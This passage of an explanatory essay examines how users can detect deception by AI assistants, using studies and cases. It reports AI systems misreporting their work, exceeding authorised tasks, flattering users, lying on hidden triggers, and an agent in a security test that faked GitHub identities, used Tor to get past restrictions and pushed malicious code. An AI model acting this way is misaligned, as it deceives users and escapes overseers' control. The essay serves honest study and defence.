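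None of the experiments in which people faced a deceptive AI measured unprompted reassurance or attempts to discourage a second opinion. The closest evidence on discouraging second opinions again comes from the bookshop experiment, where chatbots attached caveats to books that competed with sponsored ones. That is much milder than telling a patient not to consult a pharmacist. Even so, this sign deserves some weight, because a seller's assistant has a reason to keep users from checking its answers, while an honest assistant has no obvious one. The absence of the sign is little evidence of honesty, because an assistant can add "see your doctor if symptoms persist" to any answer, and most people who read that will not make an appointment.

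### How confident deceptive answers sound

The evidence on certainty is more direct. *Confidently Deceptive* distinguishes how likely a speaker thinks a claim is to be true from how firmly he stands behind it. People hear both as confidence. The two usually go together in sincere speakers, but a liar can firmly defend a claim he believes is false.

The researchers asked language models to give each of their answers two ratings from 0 to 1, one for how likely it was to be correct (reported belief) and one for how firmly they could defend it if challenged (commitment). A separate model read each answer and the reasoning behind it and marked the deceptive ones, mostly in agreement with human judges. The researchers told the models to answer falsely in some tests, and in others only gave them a situation that made deception tempting, such as advertising counterfeit luxury fashion.

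In one set of tempting situations, the model Qwen3-32B rated its deceptive answers 0.35 on average for belief, compared with 0.81 for its other answers. The gap in commitment was much smaller, with 0.56 for deceptive answers and 0.74 for the others. So the model rated its deceptive answers as probably wrong but still fairly easy to defend.

A reader sees neither rating unless he asks for it. Student volunteers rated how confident 231 answers sounded on a ten-point scale. The answers they considered deceptive averaged 7.44 and the rest 7.85, so a doctor who treated overconfidence as a red flag would have found little difference, and the deceptive answers sounded slightly less confident. Volunteers also compared pairs of deceptive answers to the same question. In 37 of the 47 comparisons where they preferred one answer, they said the one with the higher commitment was more likely to influence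 them. The two answers came from differently trained versions of Qwen, so other differences in wording could explain the preference.

Whoever writes the instructions can also adjust how certain the assistant sounds. When the researchers told Qwen to give a false answer that appeared honest, its deceptive answers averaged 0.44 for commitment in one set of scenarios. When they also demanded maximum certainty, commitment rose to 0.85, while reported belief stayed below 0.08.

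This suggests that the doctor might do better to ask the assistant how likely its answer is to be true. In the tempting situations, Qwen rated a randomly chosen deceptive answer as less likely to be true than a randomly chosen other answer about 88 per cent of the time (guessing would give 50). For another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, the figure was 72 per cent. Qwen still rated its deceptive answers lower, at 0.46 compared with 0.77 for the others, when it saw only the question and its answer in a new conversation.

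That is far better than the festival's players did, but the result may not apply to the man's assistant. In many of the scenarios, the model was helping someone deceive a third party, and it isn't clear what "correct" means for an advertisement. Qwen rated its advice on making counterfeits look authentic as almost certainly incorrect, but that rating could refer to the fake goods or to the ethics of selling them. When not instructed to deceive, two other models, GPT-OSS-20B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, gave too few usable deceptive answers to show whether the pattern held for them.

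Self-ratings clearly failed to expose false answers in some models. The researchers tested models that others had trained to answer factual questions falsely whenever a message contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a woman's name. Two of these models rated their false answers at 0.84 and 0.87, as if they believed them. No one tested a model trained to manipulate its ratings. A seller that wanted its assistant to deny a side effect would also have reason to want the assistant to rate that denial highly.

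### What a hedge is worth

The festival game lets us calculate how much a sign should change the doctor's mind. Hedges such as "perhaps" appeared in 29.8 per cent of the deceptive agent's answers and 16.6 per cent of the honest agent's. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.8.

At the festival, one of the two agents was always guilty, so each started with a 50 per cent chance of being the guilty one. A single hedged answer multiplies the odds of guilt by 1.8, from 1:1 to 1.8:1, or a probability of about 64 per cent. Nobody knows how often real assistants deceive people, but if 1 per cent of their answers were deceptive, a hedged answer would move the odds of deception from 1:99 to 1.8:99, or a probability of only about 1.8 per cent.

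Three independent signs of the same strength would each multiply the odds by 1.8, together bringing the probability of deception to about 5.5 per cent. But if each sign appeared as often as hedges did, only about 26 of every 1,000 deceptive answers would show all three, so a doctor who waited for three signs would miss about 97 per cent of the deceptions. The signs at the festival were also probably not independent, because an agent that is trying to divert a question may hedge, trail off and ask something in return in the same answer.

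Reading more answers doesn't help a doctor who counts a single hedge as a flag. At the festival's rates, and assuming the answers are independent, a deceptive agent would hedge at least once in 97 per cent of ten-answer conversations and an honest one in 84 per cent. The likelihood ratio for "at least one hedge" is therefore below 1.2. The doctor would suspect nearly every agent, much as doctors using a long list of red flags for back pain suspect nearly every patient.

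Hedging may be an even weaker sign of deception in medical answers. Candussio and colleagues counted 19 Italian expressions as hedges, including the words for "could" and "should". By that count, the sign would point to an honest assistant that told the man his tablets could be causing the dizziness, and not to the seller's assistant, which told him flatly that they were not the cause.

### Signs that are expensive to fake or hide

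Behaviour can reveal something about a person when it would take a deceiver too much effort to copy. *Undermining Mental Proof* (Wojtowicz and DeDeo, 2024) traces this idea to the economist Michael Spence, who applied it to education, and the biologist Amotz Zahavi, who applied it to animals. For example, some gazelles leap into the air when wild dogs are near. A gazelle that could barely escape couldn't spare the strength to leap, and the dogs tend to chase the gazelles that leap less.

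An observer can rely on a display if honest people gain by making it and deceivers would lose. Suppose that persuading someone is worth 10, and that an honest person gives up 4 to make a certain display while a deceiver gives up 16. The honest person gains 6 overall and the deceiver would lose 6, so only honest people make the display. If a machine lets everyone make it by giving up only 4, deceivers also gain 6, and observers can no longer use the display to tell them from honest people. If the machine instead halves what each gives up, to 2 and 8, deceivers still gain 2 when persuasion is worth 10. The display would then be reliable only when persuasion is worth between 2 and 8.

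Wojtowicz and DeDeo apply this to apologies. A detailed apology shows that the writer understands what he did wrong and cared enough to think about it, at least if he had to write it himself. They cite experiments in which people found an apology less sincere, and were less willing to forgive, when the writer had relied heavily on AI. Using AI only to correct the spelling did not have these effects, presumably because the writer had still done the thinking.

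Many of a clinician's red flags depend on lying being difficult. A lying patient needs memory and composure to keep his story consistent and answer smoothly, and sometimes he fails. An assistant, by contrast, can write a calm, detailed and friendly denial as easily as an equally calm, detailed and friendly warning.

Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, calls an assistant's fluency, helpfulness and apparent lack of self-interest "honest non-signals". The fluency is real, but it isn't evidence of careful thought about the subject, as it often would be in a person. People have learned to discount an advertiser's praise because they know it takes him no effort. Maynard thinks they find it harder to discount an assistant's answer because it looks like something that took a knowledgeable person time and attention. This is a hypothesis about how people respond, and his paper deliberately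 leaves aside systems built to manipulate. The hypothesis seems to apply to them too, since a manipulative assistant can be as fluent and attentive as any other.

An assistant's words still have some value. Economists use the term "cheap talk" for communication that is free to send and binds nobody. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) summarises their work as showing that such talk can be informative when the speaker's and listener's interests are close enough, and that a reliable history can make it more credible. The seller and the man both want him to know when the pharmacy opens, but their interests may differ when he asks about side effects.

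The bookshop experiment measured how easily an instruction can suppress signs of deception. Salvi and colleagues compared chatbots' descriptions of sponsored books with their descriptions of other books in the same conversation.

| Feature of the descriptions | Gap with open persuasion | Gap when told to hide the intent |
|---|---|---|
| Links to the reader's tastes | 65 points more common for sponsored books | 33 points more |
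| Caveats and warnings | 55 points less common for sponsored books | 38 points less |
| Flat, perfunctory description | 42 points less common for sponsored books | 8 points less |
| Length | 67 words longer for sponsored books | 29 words longer |

One sentence in the instructions was enough to shrink all of these gaps. But hiding also lowered the share of readers who chose a sponsored book, from 61 to 41 per cent. In a statistical analysis by Salvi and colleagues, the reduced use of persuasive tactics accounted for a little over half of that fall, though this is again only a correlation. A seller who wants to persuade many customers may therefore have to accept some visible signs. The drug seller needs much less, since one false sentence about dizziness could keep the man on his tablets.

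### No honest twin

The formula that picked out the festival's deceiver three times in four used the differences between two agents, one of them honest, that ran on the same model and answered questions about the same crime. Ordinary users can't make that comparison. The man's doctor has only one assistant, so if it hedges in 30 per cent of its answers, she can't tell whether it is deceiving her or is just cautious.

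A clinician can compare a patient who reports dizziness with the hundreds of other people with dizziness she has met, and she may also know how he talked last year. For the assistant, the right comparison would be the same model answering the same question without the seller's instructions. The seller could run that test, but she can't. She could compare the assistant's answers about side effects with its answers about deliveries, but an honest assistant would also write differently about the two, because one subject is more uncertain than the other.

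Another company's assistant can't replace the honest twin, because models have their own styles, and a difference in hedging may reflect only how their developers trained them. The same sign can even have opposite meanings in different tasks. The festival's deceiver hedged more than its honest counterpart, while the bookshop's chatbots hedged less about the books they were promoting than about the others. A doctor who had learned at the festival to distrust hedging would have trusted the bookshop's chatbots most when they were promoting a book.

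Maynard points out that much of people's wariness is learned. They became sceptical of advertising over the twentieth century, and they may adapt to AI too. But a user would find it hard to learn the signs of deception the way a nurse learns to recognise an infection. Kahneman and Klein argue that trustworthy intuition requires a regular environment and good feedback, and these conditions are hard to meet with an AI assistant. A user who believes a deceptive answer usually doesn't find out, and a company can replace the model behind an assistant without her noticing, so the signs she learned last year may be wrong.

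The festival game did provide feedback, since players could reread the conversation after learning which agent was the deceiver. Someone who played it fifty times might well get better at detecting when GPT-4.1 is playing a guilty chatbot in Italian, but it is unknown whether they would also get better at detecting deception by a drug seller's AI assistant.

### When a flag is still useful

Even so, red flags can still be useful. A flag doesn't have to prove anything to make a check worthwhile, and a check can take very little effort.

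If a check would reveal any deception, it is worth making when the probability of deception multiplied by the harm exceeds the effort of checking. After one hedge, the probability is 1.8 per cent, so the harm has to be at least 56 times the effort. If the answer contains no hedge, the probability is about 0.84 per cent and the harm has to be at least 119 times the effort. Opening the leaflet takes the man a minute, and staying on the wrong tablets could mean weeks of dizziness or a bad fall, so he should open it whether or not the assistant hedged. The hedge changes the right decision only when the harm is between 56 and 119 times the effort. A check can also catch honest errors, so checking is worthwhile at lower levels of harm than these.

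A person should rarely rely on an assistant's manner to decide whether to make an easy check on something important. Manner is more useful for deciding where to look. If the assistant answers five questions directly but avoids the one about side effects, the man knows to read the side effects section of the leaflet first.

Some flags also concern what the assistant claims, and the doctor can judge these from her own knowledge. She knows that drugs for blood pressure often cause dizziness, so a flat denial strikes her as wrong however politely the assistant words it. Suppose, for illustration, that such a denial appears in 60 per cent of deceptive answers about the drug and 2 per cent of the rest. Its likelihood ratio is then 30, and it would raise a 1 per cent suspicion of deception to about 23 per cent. An honest but mistaken assistant could make the same denial, so it is better evidence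 that the answer is false than that anyone meant to deceive, though evidence that the answer is false may be all the doctor needs to treat her patient.

This protection covers only the subjects she knows. Physicians' resistance to wrong explanations about skin, as far as it was real, came from their medical training. If she asks an assistant whether to move her pension, she is as much a layperson as the man is about his tablets, and she can rely only on her experience with evasive patients. If that experience makes her feel that she could tell when she was being deceived, she may be in more danger than he is.

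Anyone can use a flag about incentives, because it doesn't depend on expertise or on the assistant's manner. Wu, Liu and Oktar (2025) use the term motivational vigilance for people's attention to the motives behind what others tell them. This is harder with an assistant than with a salesman. Maynard observes that an assistant has no visible commission to earn, and that when people see no motive, they lose one of their main reasons to doubt. But he adds that the organisation deploying it may have interests, and a user can often find out which organisation that is.

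Knowing who owns the assistant changes the probability the doctor starts with. She might reasonably put the chance of deception at 10 per cent rather than 1 when an assistant owned by a drug's seller answers a question about that drug's drawbacks. Both numbers are guesses. A hedge would then raise her estimate to about 17 per cent, while the same hedge from an assistant with nothing to sell would leave it below 2. The motive raises her estimate far more than the hedge does. It also helps her choose which answers to check, since the seller has a reason to mislead people about side effects but not about opening hours.

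This flag fails if the owner conceals an interest, because neither the site's appearance nor the assistant's tone will then make her suspicious. Even if she notices a motive, she may still be swayed by it. The bookshop's customers bought books labelled "Sponsored" almost as readily as unlabelled ones.

### When there is no flag

A red flag is a reason to check an answer, but the absence of red flags is only weak evidence of honesty. At the festival, 70.2 per cent of the deceptive agent's answers contained no hedge, compared with 83.4 per cent of the honest agent's. The likelihood ratio for a missing hedge is therefore 0.84, which lowers a 50 per cent suspicion of deception to about 46 per cent. If three independent signs with that ratio were all missing, the suspicion would still be about 37 per cent.

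People are likely to be more reassured by this than they should be. Maynard, drawing on the psychologist Dan Sperber's work on how people guard against misinformation, describes human vigilance as lopsided because people look for reasons to doubt what they hear and provisionally accept it if they find none. If nothing in an answer bothers the doctor, she moves on to the next one.

The inference gets worse once deceivers know what people look for. Suppose a company instructs its deceptive assistant to avoid hedging, and it now hedges in only 5 per cent of its answers while honest assistants still hedge in 16.6 per cent. A missing hedge then has a likelihood ratio of about 1.14 and slightly raises suspicion, while a hedge has a ratio of about 0.3 and lowers it considerably. The doctor couldn't use these ratios either, because she can't know whether the company gave such an instruction.

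Some deceptions produce no red flags to suppress. If the seller's assistant had made only its two true statements, it would not have contradicted itself, invented a figure, flattered the man or discouraged him from asking anyone else. His doctor might notice that the drug's own side effects are missing, because she knows they belong there, but the man would have to read the leaflet to find out.

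## How misleading behaviour by deployed assistants came to light

Outside the laboratory, nobody knows in advance which AI is deceptive, so someone has to notice that something is wrong and then work out whether it was deception or a mistake. Court papers, company statements and news reports describe how this happened in five cases from 2023 to 2026. Three involve models that became public products. The other two come from tests of versions the public could not use, where testers had records that users don't get.

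### Court decisions that nobody could find

In 2022, Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over an injury he said he suffered on a flight. When the airline replied that he had sued too late, one of his lawyers, Steven Schwartz, asked ChatGPT to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline for suing. ChatGPT answered that a bankruptcy does this. When Schwartz asked for court decisions in support, it "complied by making them up", the judge wrote in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (Castel, 2023). When he asked to see the opinion in one of them, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, ChatGPT answered "Certainly!", according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawyer Explains How He Used ChatGPT to Produce Filing*.

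The opposing lawyers, who represented Avianca, looked for the cases and told the court in March 2023 that they couldn't find most of them. The court searched too, and the clerk of the appeals court that had supposedly decided *Varghese* confirmed that the decision was not authentic.

A lawyer could also have seen from the text that *Varghese* was invented. Castel calls its legal analysis "gibberish". The opinion mentions a claim over the death of George Scaria Varghese, then describes an Anish Varghese who couldn't board an overbooked flight. One of the three judges it names sits on a different appeals court. Another of the invented decisions cites itself as precedent. A careful reader without legal training might have noticed the change of plaintiff, but probably not the misplaced judge. Schwartz had only excerpts when he wrote the first filing, so he had less text to check for such flaws.

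He did try an outside check, but a failed search helps only if the person searching is willing to conclude that the source was wrong. He knew of free websites where anyone can look up a decision by its citation, and he testified that he had searched for *Varghese* without finding it. It isn't clear whether he did so before the first filing or only before a later one, but he didn't tell the court. He said he thought the case might be unpublished or hard to get, and that he "never thought it could be made up". This sounds like Levine's truth-default theory, although the judge found the explanation hard to believe once the airline and the court had both failed to find the cases.

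ChatGPT told Schwartz that *Varghese* "does indeed exist" and that he could find it in the main legal databases. The usual story is that this reassured a worried lawyer, but Schwartz gave two accounts of when he asked. His first affidavit suggested that the answer had misled him before he submitted the cases. He later declared that he had asked only after Judge Castel threatened sanctions, when he already suspected the truth, and that the answer confirmed his suspicion. Castel treated the conflict between these accounts as evidence of bad faith.

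ChatGPT's part in this was most likely an honest error. Schwartz asked for supporting cases and it produced text that looked like them, with no sign that it invented them for any other purpose. Its later assurance may have been sycophancy, or more text of the same kind. The judge did find that the lawyers had been deceptive. Peter LoDuca, who signed the filings, tried to gain time by telling the court that he was on holiday, when Schwartz was the one away. LoDuca admitted that this claim was false when the judge questioned him at a hearing.

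### Flattery that users compared

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, that made it much more flattering and agreeable. VentureBeat (2025) describes the model uncritically praising virtually any idea and even supporting delusions. In an example from *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, someone pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April.

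OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company missed the problem before releasing the update. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, but none of the tests required before a release measured sycophancy. The small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it and did not warn OpenAI about the flattery. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them because of the users' reactions and released the update.

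It took many users to expose ChatGPT's misleading praise. A user whose business plan ChatGPT calls brilliant can't tell from this whether the plan is good. She would need to know what ChatGPT says about bad plans, which she can learn when other people publish the praise that theirs received. OpenAI could make the same comparison on a much larger scale. It monitored user feedback and internal signals for two days after the release, and by that Sunday had concluded that something was wrong.

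The sudden change probably also helped users notice the flattery. Regular users remembered how ChatGPT had answered a week earlier, so they had something close to an honest version to compare it with, which users normally lack. If GPT-4o had been equally flattering since its launch the previous May, fewer people might have complained.

Fortune (2025) reports that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have tricked the updated model into revealing its hidden instructions. He compared these with the instructions in use after OpenAI withdrew the update. But OpenAI had rewritten the instructions on the Sunday night to reduce flattery, so even if both texts were genuine, a difference between them would not show that the original wording had caused the flattery. The company puts much of the blame on training, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which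 no copy of the instructions would reveal.

It is still unclear whether the flattery was deception. OpenAI doesn't seem to have wanted it, since Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at the company, told Fortune that it clearly went against OpenAI's stated goals. But nobody has established whether users gave undeserved praise high ratings because they believed it, which would make it deception, or only because they enjoyed reading it.

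### Reports of work that nobody watched

A user who doesn't watch an assistant carry out a task has little evidence of what it did besides its own report. In 2025, the research group Transluce reported that OpenAI's model o3 had claimed to run code that it had no means of running. Anyone who knows which tools a model has can recognise such a claim as false. This is harder with a product that can sometimes run code, because the user has to know whether it did so this time.

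Users of the released o3 noticed other fabrications. The blogger thezvi, in *o3 Is a Lying Liar*, quotes Peter Wildeford's complaint that the model tried to "sneak fabricated info" into his email drafts. Wildeford presumably caught it because he knew the subject of his own emails. Fabrications about a subject he didn't know would have been much harder to notice.

The word "sneak" suggests a purpose, but invented details in a draft could easily be honest errors. In a test with questions about people, OpenAI found that o3 made more claims overall than its earlier model o1, so it made both more accurate claims and more invented ones. Claims to have run code are more suspicious, because they concern the model's own conduct and make its work look better tested than it is. But a model that learned from programmers' writing might produce "I ran this" because programmers often write it. Like the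 case of the inside trader, this one is undecided, because we don't know whether o3 falsely denies running code as often as it falsely claims to have run it.

False reports of this kind later contributed to OpenAI's decision in September 2026 to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model showed more of what OpenAI described as deceptive behaviour than its predecessor did. In some tests, it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It also tended to go beyond its authorised tasks without asking.

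The combination is a problem for users. Suppose someone asks such an agent to sort a folder of private documents, and it sends them to an outside service without permission. If its report leaves this out, the user sees a sorted folder and an incomplete account of the work. OpenAI's testers could presumably compare the model's reports with records of its actions. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior* also says that OpenAI found more than 50 instances in which its agents had posted images supplied by ChatGPT users to photo-sharing websites. A user could hardly have learned this from the conversation unless the agent mentioned it.

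It is uncertain whether GPT-6.1 Astra's false reports were deception in the sense used here. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch* describes the model as less reliable when explaining what it had done, which could also happen if it lost track of long tasks. Knowing whether the model left out unauthorised steps more often than harmless ones would help distinguish these explanations. The three articles all draw on one Wall Street Journal report, so their agreement adds little evidence.

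### False identities on GitHub

The clearest deception in the five cases targeted a stranger rather than a user. In *Incident Report* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, describes tests in which agents had to solve a hacking challenge. The agents had open internet access and ran without the developers' usual misuse filters. One agent, running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project on GitHub, a website where programmers share code and propose changes to it.

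The agent researched the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. It then created several false identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the code. When someone publicly challenged its proposal, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered taking on a new identity.

The maintainer rejected the code without seeing any of the agent's logs. He also had less need to judge whether the people recommending it were honest, because he could examine the code itself. Few users of the finished program could have done that. AISI mentions that a member of the public also suspected malicious code and opened it in a secure, isolated environment.

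AISI discovered the behaviour separately, after its security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that disguises where internet traffic comes from, on 28 July 2026. Staff then reviewed the agent's activity and found the proposed change. The unauthorised activity had begun three days before the alert. The agent had used Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub. An agent that told the same lies without using Tor might not have triggered the alert.

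This was attempted deception. Nobody had instructed the agent to deceive, and it used false identities to further its task by making it seem that other people supported the code. AISI doesn't know when the agent understood that its actions affected the real world. Its technical paper, as quoted by Willison (2026), also leaves open whether the model recognised that its targets were real people. It may have thought the maintainer was part of the exercise. If so, the case is weaker evidence of how the model would treat people it knew to be real, but the maintainer would still have been deceived if he had believed the false identities.

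### What it took to expose them

| Case | What exposed it | Could an ordinary user have exposed it? | Deception? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented court decisions | A search for the cases | Yes, by looking them up | Probably honest error |
| GPT-4o's flattery | Many users' reports and OpenAI's data | Hardly alone, more easily with others | Undecided |
| o3's claims about its work | Knowledge of its tools, or of the facts in a draft | Sometimes | Undecided |
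| False identities on GitHub | A maintainer's review; separately, a network alert and logs | Only with the skill to judge the code | Yes, attempted |
| GPT-6.1 Astra's reports | OpenAI's internal tests | Rarely | Undecided, though OpenAI calls it deceptive |

Nobody in these cases seems to have caught a system through the signs that the festival's formula used, such as hedges or answers phrased as questions. The tone of GPT-4o's answers did matter, but the tone was itself the problem. A reader who knew the subject could also spot a falsehood in the text, as an attentive lawyer would have spotted the invented court opinions.

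The case most likely to be an honest error was also the easiest for a user to check, because it involved a citation the user could look up. A system that merely makes mistakes has no reason to avoid giving citations, but a deceptive one may have a reason to keep its falsehoods where the user can't check them, such as in an account of its own actions. Five cases are too few to establish a pattern, especially with three still undecided.

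### Why the cases can't give a base rate

A list of discovered deceptions leaves out those that nobody noticed. This selection effect makes the listed cases unrepresentative of the rest. The number of known deceptions is the total number multiplied by the share that people discover, and readers can't work out either figure from the list.

Suppose assistants produce 100 crude deceptions and 10,000 subtle ones in a year, and people discover half of the crude ones but only one in a thousand of the subtle ones. The public will hear of 50 crude deceptions and 10 subtle ones, and may conclude that deception is rare and usually crude. The same 60 cases could also come from a total of only 120 deceptions, if people discovered half of each kind.

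Publicity can also make a problem look more common than it is. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* puts ChatGPT's weekly users in 2025 at 500 million. If one in a million of them posted a shocking answer, there would be 500 such posts, enough to keep the story in the news for days. Magnus writes that "everybody has anecdotes" about chatbots' mistakes, but anecdotes don't show how many conversations went without one.

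AISI's tests do have such a count, because staff reviewed all 122 runs. They found unauthorised actions in ten, or about 8 per cent. Nine were among the 43 runs with Mythos 5 and one was among the 35 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But the unauthorised actions did not always involve deception, and the runs were not independent, since some agents found and used accounts that earlier ones had left behind. The challenge was also hard, and in some runs faulty instructions made it seem impossible to succeed within the rules. These figures therefore can't be used to estimate how often an assistant would deceive someone asking about blood pressure tablets.

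AISI is auditing its earlier evaluations for similar behaviour that it may have missed. According to Rai, OpenAI has also been reviewing what its newer models did during testing and says it may find more incidents. Measuring how often deployed assistants mislead users would require a similar review of ordinary use. Investigators would need to take a random sample of conversations, including ones that nobody complained about, and examine the instructions and logs behind each.

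None of the five cases involved a company that had secretly told its assistant to mislead customers, as the drug seller does. This is only weak evidence that such instructions are rare. AISI and OpenAI published what they found in their own tests, but the seller holds the instructions and logs that would expose it and has good reason to keep them private. The man with the dizziness might report a wrong answer about his tablets, but without those records the answer would look like an honest error.

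## What checks outside the conversation add

An outside check tests an assistant's answer against something other than the conversation. The airline's lawyers could look for the court decisions and the GitHub maintainer could read the code, so neither had to judge whether an AI was being honest. A non-expert can make several such checks.

In Anthropic's *How people check Claude's work* (2026), 51 per cent of 129 people who had signed up for the company's courses described checking Claude's work against something external, such as a document, another person or another AI. Most participants were heavy users, so the figure is weak evidence about other users. The obstacle to checking that participants named most often was their own lack of expertise, though Anthropic had expected it to be a lack of time. Non-experts therefore need checks that don't require knowing the subject.

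### Asking again

The easiest check is to open a new conversation and ask the question in neutral words. This can expose flattery, because the new conversation doesn't include the opinion the assistant agreed with. It can also expose invented facts that change from one attempt to the next. But it won't expose errors that the model makes every time, and it usually won't expose a seller's instruction to the assistant, because the seller's website adds it to every conversation.

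Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, measured how reliably models follow instructions to steer customers. They had 15 models play a company's chat assistant and advise customers choosing between two options. In one case, an airline customer could take a $150 voucher or a $420 refund, and without a sales goal the model recommended the refund in all 20 attempts. The researchers then told each model to get customers to take the option it had not recommended. Google's Gemini models pushed that option in about nine out of ten replies. At that rate, a customer who asked twice would get the sales pitch both times about 81 per cent of the time, so a matching second answer shouldn't reassure him.

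A user can also paste the answer into a new conversation and ask whether anything in it is false. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, tested this at Anthropic on Claude models in five situations where the models lied. Three of the situations involved special training to lie or conceal something. When a model judged a quoted transcript of its own answers, it rated a randomly chosen lie as more suspect than a randomly chosen honest answer about 82 per cent of the time. This worked better than asking in the same conversation whether the last answer was a lie. But nobody had trained these models to defend their lies in other conversations. The man should also paste the answer somewhere other than the seller's website, because the same instruction would apply there.

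### Asking questions with known answers

Testing an assistant on familiar facts, which Magnus calls calibration, can expose one that is generally unreliable. A good record is less informative. An assistant that is wrong 10 per cent of the time would still answer 30 questions in a row correctly about 4 per cent of the time, so a perfect score on 30 questions only makes an error rate above 10 per cent unlikely, and only on similar questions. The questions a non-expert can check without help are mostly easy ones about well-known facts, on which a model has had plenty of text to learn from.

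Deception may also depend on the subject or the wording. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) trained one model to do badly on maths questions in English but normally in any other language, and another to invent citations when answering questions about AI safety. Wang and colleagues collected multiple-choice questions that Claude Sonnet 3.7 answered correctly when the wording was neutral, but incorrectly when the user seemed to want the answer for something harmful. Someone who tested these models only on subjects or in languages that didn't trigger the behaviour could have recorded a perfect score.

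A better test question is one where the assistant's owner has the same reason to mislead. The man could find another side effect in the leaflet, such as headaches, and ask the seller's assistant about it. If it denies the headaches, he should distrust what it says about dizziness. If it admits them, he has learned much less, because the seller may care more about one side effect than another.

### Opening the sources

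If the assistant cites a source, the user can look it up and may find that it doesn't exist, as with the lawyers' court decisions, or that it doesn't support the claim. Some of the people Anthropic interviewed now require Claude to quote its source before it gives advice, which makes it quicker to compare the claim with the source. This check exposes false statements, whether errors or lies, but it can miss an omission, so the man should also read the part of the leaflet where bad news would be.

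He should also choose for himself which sources to open. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) analyses when a person's spot checks justify accepting a claim from a much more capable AI. In its example, an organiser checks a conference schedule that has to meet J requirements. If the schedule breaks at least one of them, checking one at random has at least a 1/J chance of finding a problem, whatever the AI says. Similarly, if one of ten citations is false, opening five at random gives a 50 per cent chance of finding it. That guarantee no longer holds if the assistant suggests which five to open.

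### Asking another company's assistant

Asking another assistant is a good way to expose a seller's instruction, because the other assistant hasn't received it. In Jiang and colleagues' tests, nine openly available models pushed the option they didn't favour in 13.9 per cent of replies without a sales goal and 54.1 per cent with one. Even the same model can therefore be a useful check if the user reaches it through its developer's own app. This gives the user something close to an honest version of the seller's assistant for comparison, but she would have to know which model the seller uses.

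Asking another assistant is less useful for finding honest errors, because models tend to make the same ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on 14,042 four-option questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option about 60 per cent of the time, compared with the 33 per cent expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies.

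Suppose two assistants are each right about 80 per cent of the time on such questions. If their errors were independent and spread evenly over the wrong options, an answer they agreed on would be right 98 per cent of the time. Now suppose that when one is wrong, the other is also wrong half the time, and that when both are wrong, they give the same answer 60 per cent of the time. An answer they agree on is then right 92 per cent of the time. Agreement still helps, but the shared answer is about four times as likely to be wrong as it would be if their errors were independent.

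Checking an answer with other assistants doesn't necessarily show whether it is right, because assistants can make the same mistakes. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) put legal questions to 15 models. At least one model was right on 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the majority answer was right on only 84.3 per cent, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, while the usual figure for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3.

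How often two models make the same mistake varies from pair to pair. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) gives four example pairs. When at least one model in a pair was wrong, both gave the same wrong answer in 2.1 to 46.5 per cent of cases, depending on the pair. Some second opinions are therefore much more independent than others, but a user has no easy way to know which.

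Shared training text is only one cause of the agreement that should worry a user. If the man says he is sure the tablets are harmless, two assistants may both flatter him by agreeing. Two sites might agree because both earn money from the drug's manufacturer. In each case, the second source is like the follower who believes whatever Goldman's guru believes.

Disagreement between assistants is more useful, because it shows that at least one of them is wrong. The user still doesn't know which one, but does know which claim to check.

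### Asking a person, and the drug question

A pharmacist usually takes longer to consult than anything else on the list, but she can notice what an answer leaves out. She can also ask what other tablets the man takes, which he might not think to mention. She will miss whatever she doesn't know, and her check is hardly independent if she looks up the answer with the same assistant. The man should ask his question before he shows her the assistant's answer, because the doctors in the skin study deferred more to the AI when they saw its suggestion first.

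The table is a rough judgment of which checks would reveal the problem with the answer about his tablets, depending on its cause.

| Check | Honest error | Flattery | Seller's false denial | Seller's omission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask again in neutral words | Only if the error varies | Usually | Rarely | Rarely |
| Ask about familiar facts | Only if errors are common | Rarely | Only with questions about the seller's drugs | Rarely |
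| Read the leaflet's section on side effects | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ask another company's assistant | Unless it shares the error | If the wording is neutral | Usually | Usually |
| Ask the pharmacist | Usually | Usually | Usually | Usually |

Suppose the seller has told its assistant to deny side effects. The man asks again and gets the same answer, then asks when the shop closes and is told the correct time. Then he opens the leaflet and within a minute reads that dizziness is a side effect to report to a doctor. Because the leaflet happens to be in the box, he could have skipped the two weaker checks.

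He now knows that the assistant had no good grounds for ruling out the tablets, but not whether they are causing his dizziness, which could have another cause. He should ask the pharmacist or his doctor before he changes anything. He also can't tell from the leaflet whether the assistant lied, though he has more reason to suspect the seller if another company's assistant names dizziness as a side effect straight away.

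### A second program that gives warnings

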